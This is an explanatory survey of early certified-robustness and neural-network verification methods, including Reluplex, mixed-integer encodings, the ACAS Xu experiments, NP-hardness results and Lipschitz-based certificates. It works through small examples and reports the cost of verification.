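# Early certified-robustness methods: what they assumed about the network and what they cost to run

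## What a robustness certificate proves, and what counts as a small feedforward network

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning research. Its methods take a trained classifier and one of its inputs, such as a photograph, and try to prove that no small change to the input can alter the classifier's answer. Interest in such proofs grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary to a person but that an attacker has changed very slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them.

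Researchers at first tested defences against adversarial examples by attacking them, which can show only that the attacks tried so far have failed. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, recall that attackers broke many of the defences submitted to one leading conference before the review period was over. A proof rules out every attack of the stated size, including those not yet invented. But Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, wrote in May 2018 that the early proof methods were possible only for "relatively small feedforward networks". Both "small" and "feedforward" have more specific meanings there than in ordinary use.

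### The ball, the margin and the certificate

A classifier f takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A robustness property must specify which changes to the input count as small. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x₀ is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε, and its shape depends on the norm, the measure of distance written ‖·‖. The ℓ∞ norm allows every pixel to change at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε. For an input of just two numbers, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc. Wong and colleagues worked mainly with ℓ∞ balls, of radius 0.1 or 0.3 for images of digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, and of radius 2/255 or 8/255 for colour photographs. A change of 1/255 is one step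 of brightness in an ordinary digital image.

Now let y be the correct class and j some rival class. The margin is the score of y minus the score of j. If c is the vector with +1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 everywhere else, the margin at x′ equals c·f(x′), and robustness becomes a question about an optimisation problem:

minimise c·f(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε

If the minimum is positive, the rival's score stays below the correct one everywhere in the ball. A classifier with ten classes has nine rivals, each with its own minimisation problem, and a proof that all nine minima are positive is a certificate for x₀. This formulation is still in use; *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) sets out the same minimisation.

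A certificate covers only one input and the ball around it, and it does not by itself show that the prediction is right. When the true label is unknown, as it is for a classifier in use, one can replace y with the predicted class and run the same calculation. But as Wong and Kolter point out, the network may then be predicting the same wrong class throughout the ball. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies. Robust error is the remaining share.

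Many verification algorithms also implicitly assume exact real numbers, whereas networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step, so the computed outputs can differ slightly from the exact ones. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that this causes trouble for the referees of an annual contest between verification programs, because the sign of a margin extremely close to zero can depend on the software that evaluates the network.

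### A sequential network, and one small enough to check by hand

Most of the early methods assume a network of the following form, in the notation of Wong and Kolter:

z₁ = x

ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, for i = 1, …, k − 1

zᵢ = max(0, ẑᵢ), for i = 2, …, k − 1

f(x) = ẑₖ

Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights Wᵢ and adds a vector bᵢ. The function max(0, ·), known as the ReLU, then replaces every negative result with zero. A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image classifiers, has the same form, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication in which many of the weights are equal. The numbers in the intermediate layers are the network's hidden units. The network is sequential, meaning that layer i + 1 takes its input only from layer i.

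The ReLUs make the minimisation hard. Without them, the margin would be a single linear function, w·x + b, and its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball could be computed directly as w·x₀ + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). With them, the network is only piecewise linear. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, sort ReLUs by their behaviour over the ball. If a ReLU's input is never negative, the unit is stably active and passes its input on unchanged. If the input is never positive, the unit is stably inactive and outputs zero. Both kinds are linear over the ball. The difficulty comes from the unstable ReLUs, whose input can take either sign.

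A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show this. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the point (0, 0), and let

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

margin = C − a₁ − a₂

The correct class has a constant score C, which is either 3.5 or 2.5, and the only other class has the score a₁ + a₂. Both ReLUs are unstable because their inputs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each range from −2 to 2 over the square.

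Checking the possible states of the two units gives the true worst case. When both are active, x₂ cancels and a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only a₁ is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂, and when only a₂ is active, it is x₁ − x₂; both are also at most 2. When neither is active, the sum is 0. So a₁ + a₂ never exceeds 2, which it reaches along the whole edge x₁ = 1 of the square, and the smallest margin is C − 2. This is 1.5 for C = 3.5 and 0.5 for C = 2.5, so both versions are robust. Each unit can reach 2 on its own, a₁ at the corner (1, 1) and a₂ at the corner (1, −1), but never at the same input, and a method that doesn't account for this will underestimate the margin.

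### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Two unstable ReLUs gave four cases to check, and n of them can give as many as 2ⁿ. A good algorithm skips most of the cases, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in general. Researchers have responded in two ways.

A complete verifier works on the exact problem, which Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe as finding the sign of a global minimum. If the minimum is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the input at which it occurs is a counterexample, that is, an adversarial example. Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches one of these answers. With a time limit, as Tjeng and colleagues observe, it also leaves some inputs undecided, though the user can always settle more of them by waiting longer.

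An incomplete verifier makes the exact problem easier by replacing the set of values that the network can produce with a larger set that has a simpler shape, a step called relaxation. It then minimises the margin over the larger set. Since that set contains every real output, the result is a lower bound on the true minimum, and a positive bound is a valid certificate. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the point where the margin is negative may be one that no input can produce. In the example with C = 2.5, where the true minimum is 0.5, a method that computed a lower bound of 0.2 would certify the network, but one that computed −0.2 would not.

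The scoring of the 2026 competition reflects these priorities by penalizing wrong answers heavily, since "proving" a false property defeats the purpose of verification. According to Ladner and colleagues, a program earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, an incomplete verifier certifies 900 of those, and an attack succeeds on 30 of the other 50. The robust error, which is the share of images without a certificate, is 10%. The worst possible attack could cause an error between 8% and 10%, because 20 images have neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example. A complete verifier with enough time would settle those 20. Robust error is thus an upper bound on the error under the worst possible attack, and a high value can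 mean that the network is fragile or only that the verification method is loose.

Better engineering can narrow this gap only so far. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) cite a theoretical result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that, despite considerable progress, complete verification of challenging properties is still often infeasible on a reasonable computing budget.

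### Verifying a finished network, and training one to be verifiable

Certified training uses a verifier while the network's weights are being set, whereas the methods described so far take the weights as fixed. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the right answer. Training for robustness would ideally reduce the worst-case loss over the ball, but computing that loss exactly is as hard as complete verification. Tjeng and colleagues distinguish two substitutes. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst input an attack finds, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a small value doesn't prove the network is robust. Certified training minimises an upper bound computed by an incomplete verifier, so when the bound is small, the true worst-case loss must be small too.

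Li (2023) notes in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* that a network can be hard to certify either because it is fragile or because its weights suit the method badly, and that certified training addresses both problems. Certification methods often give useless bounds or take very long to run on a network that has had only ordinary training, but not on a specially trained network of the same size.

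The drawback is speed. A verifier that needs one second per image can check 1,000 test images in under 17 minutes. A training run that makes 100 passes over 60,000 images would need the same calculation six million times, which would take about 69 days if done one image at a time. "Small" therefore means a stricter limit on network size for training than for verification, and Wong and colleagues were writing mainly about training.

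### Two meanings of "feedforward"

In ordinary usage, a feedforward network, unlike a recurrent one, has no loops. Information travels from input to output and never returns to a layer it has already passed. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses the term this way, defining these networks as directed acyclic graphs.

Residual networks, or ResNets, are feedforward by that definition. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced them as feedforward networks with "shortcut connections", now usually called skip connections. A skip connection carries the output of a layer past one or more later layers. In the basic residual block, a few layers compute some function F(x), and the block then adds its own input back in, giving

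y = F(x) + x

Kaiming He and colleagues found that very deep networks trained much better with skip connections, which were a standard feature of modern image classifiers by 2018.

Wong and colleagues used "feedforward" to mean sequential, with no skip connections, and Li and colleagues likewise used "feed-forward ReLU network" for the layer-by-layer form above. Usage varied at the time, even in descriptions of the same method. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) presents a technique for feedforward networks of "any architecture", but develops it only for layered ones. Two months later, Wong and colleagues listed it among the methods for simple feedforward architectures without skip connections.

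In a sequential network every equation links two neighbouring layers. To allow skip connections, Wong and colleagues write each layer as a sum over all the layers before it:

zᵢ = fᵢ₁(z₁) + fᵢ₂(z₂) + … + fᵢ,ᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁)

Here fᵢⱼ is the operation that leads from layer j to layer i, or zero if there is no link. In a sequential network, only the last term remains. If the two-unit example had a link that added x₁ directly to the rival's score, its output layer would take values from both the hidden units and the input.

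A skip connection only adds numbers together, and addition is linear, so the minimisation remains the same kind of problem. Tjeng and colleagues could treat skip connections as ordinary linear steps in their solver, and Ehlers remarks that his techniques do not depend on whether the network is layered. Skip connections do disrupt derivations that move through the network one layer at a time and rely on each layer depending only on its predecessor. Only some methods were therefore restricted to sequential networks, including those that Wong and colleagues set out to extend.

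### Wiring, operations and size

The phrase "relatively small feedforward networks" runs together limits that have different causes. One is the wiring: which layers may feed which others.

Methods also differ in which operations they can handle inside the network. Besides ReLU, a network may use smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, max pooling, which keeps only the largest of a small group of values, or batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics of the current batch of images. Bunel and colleagues explain that methods that exploit a network's piecewise linear structure cover ReLU and max pooling, but not the sigmoid or tanh. These methods can also handle batch normalisation in a finished network, where the rescaling is fixed and therefore linear. During training, however, batch normalisation makes each image's scores depend on the other images in the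 batch, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not formally cover this case.

When a tool doesn't support an operation, users can sometimes rewrite it using operations the tool does support. For example, the larger of two numbers a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), so a tool that supports only linear layers and ReLUs can in principle handle max pooling. Ehlers objects that this takes many more ReLUs. The rewritten network may then be too large for the tool to verify.

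A network's size depends on its number of inputs and its number of hidden units. Nearly all the early experiments used small images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 inputs. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and lorries, of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. In a convolutional network, the number of hidden units grows with the number of pixels. The "small" network of Wong and colleagues has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 units. Each convolutional layer halves the height and width of the image, so the network has 16 × 14 × 14 + 32 × 7 × 7 + 100 = 4,804 hidden units on MNIST and 6,244 on CIFAR-10.

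The total number of ReLUs is only a rough guide to difficulty, because stable ReLUs add little work for a verifier. Tjeng and colleagues attribute their success on larger networks partly to the large share of units that were stable. Still, these networks were much smaller than the image classifiers of the day. The ResNets that He and colleagues trained in 2015 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, had up to 152 layers and took colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 inputs.

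## Exact solvers and networks of a few hundred neurons, up to 2017

The first programs that could prove anything about a neural network worked on networks far smaller than any image classifier. Pulina and Tacchella published one in 2010, for networks with sigmoid activations. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the program replaced each sigmoid with a function made of straight pieces and passed the result to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a general-purpose tool that takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist. If a counterexample existed only because of the approximation, the program refined the straight pieces and tried again. It could handle at most 20 hidden units. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) puts the earlier limit of SMT-based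 methods even lower, at fewer than ten neurons, and estimates that practical use would require thousands.

Robustness is easy to state as a list of conditions: the network's equations, the limits of the perturbation ball, and the requirement that a rival class score at least as high as the correct one. Values that meet all of these conditions are an adversarial example, and a proof that no such values exist is a certificate. Each unstable ReLU makes the problem harder because it adds a choice between two conditions, one for each of its states. In 2016 two groups found ways to avoid these choices, but both gave up some certainty.

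Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, kept every ReLU in the state it has at the original input x₀. The network is linear on the region where all those states hold, so the search for the nearest adversarial example becomes a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints), which standard software solves quickly. This let them study a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10. But the region may cover only a small part of the ball, so the search can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out. In the two-unit example from the previous section, both ReLUs have an input of exactly zero at the centre (0, 0), and the method counts them as active. It therefore searches only the quarter of the square where x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at least zero. The smallest margin there is C − 2, which is also the minimum for the whole square,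 but the calculation does not rule out a smaller margin in the other three quarters. Bastani and colleagues therefore present their results as estimates of robustness.

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) replaced the infinitely many points in the neighbourhood with a finite set. Their tool, DLV, searches this set exhaustively for a misclassified point, working through the network layer by layer with the SMT solver Z3. The user chooses the steps between points, and the result is a proof only if these steps are minimal, which means roughly that the class cannot change undetected between two neighbouring points. Digital images have a smallest step, because each pixel takes one of 256 values, but Huang and colleagues concede that searching a region in unit steps is impractical. With ε = 0.1, each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image can take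 at least 26 values, so the ball contains at least 26⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with more than 1,100 digits.

DLV ran on networks as large as VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, although *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes its high complexity. Katz and colleagues object that DLV's proofs hold only if the finite set faithfully represents the continuous region.

### Solving every case

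The direct way to get an exact answer is to check every combination of ReLU states. Fixing the states makes the network linear, so each combination gives one linear program. The previous section did this for the four cases of the two-unit example. For instance, with both units active, the program maximises 2x₁ over the square, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. In every case a₁ + a₂ is at most 2, below the 2.5 that an adversarial example would need when C = 2.5.

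For a network with 300 unstable ReLUs, the same procedure would need up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) linear programs. Katz and colleagues observe that general SMT solvers show this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory when each ReLU is encoded as an "either-or", and that this encoding is usable only for very small networks.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex, an algorithm by Katz and colleagues, delays choosing the states of the ReLUs for as long as it can. Its name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", the classic algorithm for linear programs.

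Simplex starts from values that satisfy all the equations but may violate the bounds on individual variables, and it repairs these violations one at a time. The algorithm can change the free variables directly, and the equations then determine the dependent ones. If a dependent variable is out of bounds, the algorithm performs a pivot, rearranging an equation so that this variable trades places with a free one, and then adjusts the variable. The adjustment may push another variable out of bounds, which must then be repaired too.

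Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, b for its input and f for its output, because linear equations cannot express a ReLU. Linear equations relate b to the layer before and f to the layer after. Reluplex keeps the rule f = max(0, b) separate from these equations and allows a pair to violate it temporarily, just as simplex allows a variable to violate its bounds temporarily. When all the bounds hold but a pair still violates the rule, Reluplex changes b or f so that f = max(0, b).

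Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two hidden ReLUs, and the equations b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and output = f₁ + f₂. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero.

| x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | Output | What still needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the output is below 0.5 |
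| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ should equal max(0, b₁) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ should equal x |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ should equal −x |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

In the third and fourth rows, an equation does not balance. Reluplex gives each equation an extra variable that must equal zero, so it can treat an unbalanced equation as a variable out of bounds. The search finds a valid answer, x = 0.5, without trying the two states of either ReLU separately.

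These repairs can undo one another indefinitely. In the experiments, Reluplex split the problem in two after five repairs to the same pair. One branch requires b ≤ 0, which makes the unit inactive, and the other requires b ≥ 0, which makes it active. If every ReLU needs a split, the method is back to solving up to 2ⁿ linear programs, but that number is finite, so it eventually finishes with the right answer.

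Reluplex avoids many splits by computing tighter bounds as it runs. In the two-unit example with C = 2.5, an adversarial example needs a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.5. Neither unit can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so both units are active and a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2. This contradiction proves robustness without any splits. On larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds made splits on the rest unnecessary. When bounds contradict each other inside a branch, Reluplex also traces the contradiction back to the split that caused it, which may let it abandon several nested splits at once.

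Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, but rounding errors leave one gap in its guarantee. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and recalculates its equations if the error is too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not make them strictly sound.

Ehlers's 2017 tool Planet also splits on ReLU states. A satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program for problems whose variables are all true or false, chooses the states. Planet uses a linear relaxation of the network to rule out combinations that cannot occur.

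### The aircraft-collision networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An earlier version stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory. A set of 45 neural networks could do the same job in under 3 megabytes, with one network for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

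The first test compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a four-hour limit for each. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none of them, and Yices and MathSat answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. Reluplex answered all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds. Each question was whether an output could reach a certain value, and the answer was always yes. The comparison therefore measured how fast the solvers could find an example, which is often easier than proving that none exists.

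Proving the safety properties took much longer. Under Property 1, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in 394,517 seconds, or about 2.7 hours per network, and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs needed about 1.5 million splits, or 37,000 per network. That is a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰, but the proofs were still slow for networks of this size, which later verifiers check far faster.

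Reluplex also found a fault in one network, which was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn in a certain situation. Reluplex produced an input for which the network advised neither, confirming a discrepancy with the lookup table that had already shown up in simulations. However, Reluplex timed out on a property that covered almost all of one network's input range.

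The Reluplex robustness tests used one network with only five input variables, and checked it at five input points with five radii in the ℓ∞ norm. At one of these points, Reluplex proved robustness at every radius, but the time rose more than 2,400-fold, from 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 to 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 for 0.05, 4,344 for 0.075 and 14,560 for 0.1. A larger radius lets more ReLUs switch between active and inactive, and Reluplex may have to split into cases on each one.

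### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

Gurobi's poor result probably owed something to the way Katz and colleagues wrote the problem for it. They used a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input b and output f, where b lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0, a common form introduces a binary variable s for the unit's state:

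f ≥ b, f ≥ 0, f ≤ u·s, f ≤ b − l(1 − s), s ∈ {0, 1}

If s = 1, the first and last inequalities leave only f = b, so the unit is active. If s = 0, the second and third leave only f = 0, so it is inactive. The solver begins by letting s take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program equivalent to the relaxation in Planet. It then fixes s at 0 or 1 for individual units only if the resulting bound is not enough to decide the question.

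Any l and u that enclose the possible inputs give a correct encoding, but wide bounds make the linear program a poor approximation and force the solver to fix more states. Katz and colleagues had used a single very large constant in place of both. Tjeng and colleagues showed how much this choice matters. Their verifier computes bounds for every ReLU over the given ball before the main search starts. It first uses interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest values each term could take. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is stable and needs no binary variable. The verifier solves linear programs to tighten the bounds only for the remaining units.

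They measured the effect of each step on a convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and ε = 0.1. The full method averaged 3.52 seconds per image. The average rose to 7.77 seconds when the verifier used linear programs without first running interval arithmetic, and to 57.96 seconds when it computed the bounds over all possible images instead of only those in the ball. Replacing each separate l and u with a single symmetric bound, as several earlier mixed-integer verifiers had done, raised the average to 4,598 seconds.

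On small MNIST networks the method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The 2019 version of the paper also reports results for much larger networks, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image on eight processor cores:

| Data and ε | Type of network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | fully connected | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.69 |
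| MNIST, 0.1 | fully connected | certified | 500 | 298 | 312.43 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.52 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 135.74 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet | certified | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15.23 |

The slowest network in the table has only 500 ReLUs, while the largest, a ResNet with more than 100,000, took 15 seconds per image. The two networks with 4,804 ReLUs have the same architecture, but the one without certified training had more than four times as many unstable ReLUs and took almost 40 times as long. The ResNet had by far the most unstable ReLUs, so their number does not fully explain the run times. Tjeng and colleagues also point to the number of rival classes that the initial bounds rule out, which was about seven of the nine on average for the ResNet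 and none for the network with 500 ReLUs.

For the smaller certified network, the verifier gave a definite answer for every image in the MNIST test set, which showed that the robust error was exactly 4.38%. The best earlier methods could only place it between 4.11%, from an attack, and 5.82%, from an incomplete verifier. The results for the ResNet are less impressive than its size suggests, because certified training had reduced its accuracy so much that it misclassified 73% of the test images even without any attack.

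### What the hardness results mean

Better bounds reduce the number of cases, but they do not change the problem's worst-case difficulty. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. A fast algorithm for any one of these would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Here, a solution is an input that violates the property, and it can be checked by running the network on it.

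To show that finding such an input is hard, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a neural network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input x for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it represents "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

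1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The output is the sum of the results for all n clauses, so it can reach n only if the formula has a solution.

The construction must also prevent inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. One way is to have the network compute ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), the distance of x from ½, and require the result to be ½. The published proof uses a similar expression with a small number ε in place of ½, but requires only that the result lie between 0 and ε. That condition also allows x = ½, and if every input is ½, every clause evaluates to 1 whether or not the formula has a solution. Requiring the result to be exactly ε fixes this.

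The theorem covers properties with any linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. For robustness itself, *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves that deciding whether a ReLU classifier gives the same answer throughout an ℓ∞ ball is co-NP-complete. The problem is in co-NP because a "no" answer can be easily checked with an adversarial example.

Approximate answers are also hard to guarantee. If r₀ is the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example and r is the radius a verifier certifies, the ratio r₀/r measures how far the verifier falls short. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep this ratio within (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n neurons, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.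 The proof is for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes to the input, and it translates set cover, another hard problem, into a network.

These theorems describe the worst case. Unless P = NP, any complete verifier will be slow on some networks, even on faster computers. A particular trained network may still be quick to verify, since it need not resemble an encoded logic puzzle. On the certified network with 4,804 ReLUs, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues settled more than 95% of the images without fixing any ReLU states, although an average of 121 unstable ReLUs allows up to 2¹²¹ combinations. Approximations can also be much closer than in the worst case. On two small networks, the fast incomplete methods of Weng and colleagues certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact values.

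A trained network can be hard to verify exactly, even when it is small. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional MNIST network with fewer than 800 ReLUs, without trying to make it easy to verify. With the standard mixed-integer encoding and ε = 0.1, Gurobi failed to solve 79 of 100 cases within 30 minutes. They attribute part of the difficulty to the encoding, which accounts for the total input to a ReLU but not the separate values that make it up. Adding inequalities that account for those values made the solver about seven times faster on average.

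### Which networks these methods suited

The mixed-integer approach could handle skip connections, as the ResNet result shows. But mixed-integer encodings, like Reluplex, depend on piecewise linear activations, because the problem must become linear once the state of each unit is fixed. For a sigmoid or tanh, the solver would have to work with an approximation, as Pulina and Tacchella's program did.

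The norm also affects which solver can be used. Linear inequalities can describe an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 ball exactly because its sides are flat. An ℓ2 ball is round, so Tjeng and colleagues needed a solver for quadratic problems to find the nearest adversarial example in that norm. According to Weng and colleagues, Reluplex handles ℓ∞ directly and ℓ1 with an extension, but does not easily generalise to other norms.

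Exact methods also depend on most ReLUs being stable, which is a problem especially for convolutional image networks. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in total, whereas the adversarially trained MNIST network in the table had an average of 546 unstable ones. The inputs to these units can vary widely. A first-layer unit in the MNIST network reads 16 pixels, and if each can move by 0.1 in either direction, the unit's input can vary by 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights. These ranges feed into the next layer, and each unit in the last hidden layer combines 1,568 of the resulting values. Ordinary training does nothing to keep these ranges from including zero. Weng and colleagues found that Reluplex was feasible on MNIST only for networks with fewer than 100 neurons, although it had handled 300 on ACAS Xu.

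*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a recent attempt to extend Reluplex to convolutional networks, leaves this problem unsolved. It runs an image through the convolutional and pooling layers, then uses Reluplex to check whether small changes to the resulting features can alter the answer of the fully connected layers. It does not work out how a given change to the image can change the features, so passing the check does not certify the image. When the check fails, the method tries to reconstruct an image that would produce the altered features, which makes it more useful for finding adversarial examples than for certifying robustness. Xu and colleagues say it can currently handle only smaller networks.

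Exact solvers were too slow to use during training, even on networks that were easy to verify. Tjeng and colleagues needed about 10 hours to verify the 10,000 MNIST test images on their certified network, which they describe as the same order of magnitude as the time it took to train the network. At 3.52 seconds per solver call, the training run of six million calls described earlier would take about 244 days on the same machine. That speed is for a network whose training had already made most of its ReLUs stable. At 135.74 seconds per image, the speed for the adversarially trained network, the run would take almost 26 years.

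## Certificates for networks with one hidden layer, 2017 to 2018

Exact solvers are too slow to use during training, but the certificates that take the least compute need no solver. They multiply the maximum rate at which the network's output can change by the size of the allowed input change.

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a function f if ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin, and the margin at x₀ is m > 0, then the margin is positive at every input within a distance less than m/L of x₀.

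*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which first described adversarial examples for neural networks, also showed that multiplying the operator norms of a ReLU network's weight matrices, ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…, gives a Lipschitz constant for the network. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU contributes a factor of 1 because it never moves two values further apart. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives the formula for a general norm. The operator norm is the matrix's largest singular value for ℓ2 and the largest sum of absolute weights in any row for ℓ∞.

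In the two-unit example, the rows of the first layer are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its ℓ∞ norm is 2. The margin subtracts both units, which gives the row (−1, −1), whose norm is also 2. The product, 4, is an upper bound on how far the margin can fall over the ball of radius 1. The true maximum is 2. The margin at the centre is C, so its lower bound over the ball is C − 4. This is negative for both C = 3.5 and C = 2.5, so the method certifies neither version.

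The first factor of 2 is correct for each unit separately, but the second would be correct only if both units reached 2 at the same input, which never happens. In a deeper network this error recurs at every layer, because the product treats the worst change leaving one layer as also the worst change for the next. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 2 times too large, the final bound is 1,024 times too large. Szegedy and colleagues computed norms between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. The product of these norms is about 790,000, even without AlexNet's normalisation layers.

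Peck, Roels and colleagues also worked layer by layer in *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2017) and had the same difficulty. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers objected that a simple attack found changes several orders of magnitude larger than the bounds, but allowed that a better attack might have found smaller ones.

Norm products have the advantage of placing almost no restriction on how a network's layers are connected. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) gives rules for convolutional layers and for layers that add their inputs together, as ResNets do. The constants of the added branches sum, so a residual block y = F(x) + x has a constant of at most F's constant plus 1, and each block doubles the bound even if F's constant is only 1. Cisse and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep every layer's constant close to 1 and replaced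 the sums with weighted averages. These networks were an early version of the norm-limited networks that later provided useful certificates.

### Measuring the slope only inside the ball

A network may be steep near the boundary between two classes and almost flat around a typical image, but a global constant has to allow for the steepest place anywhere. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proposed a local bound instead. For a predicted class c, a rival j and a trial radius R, they compute

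(f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀)) / max ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖, over all y within distance R of x₀

Here ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each input. The prediction cannot change within the smaller of this distance and R. A larger R allows a larger certificate but can bring steeper regions into the ball, so the method searches for the best R.

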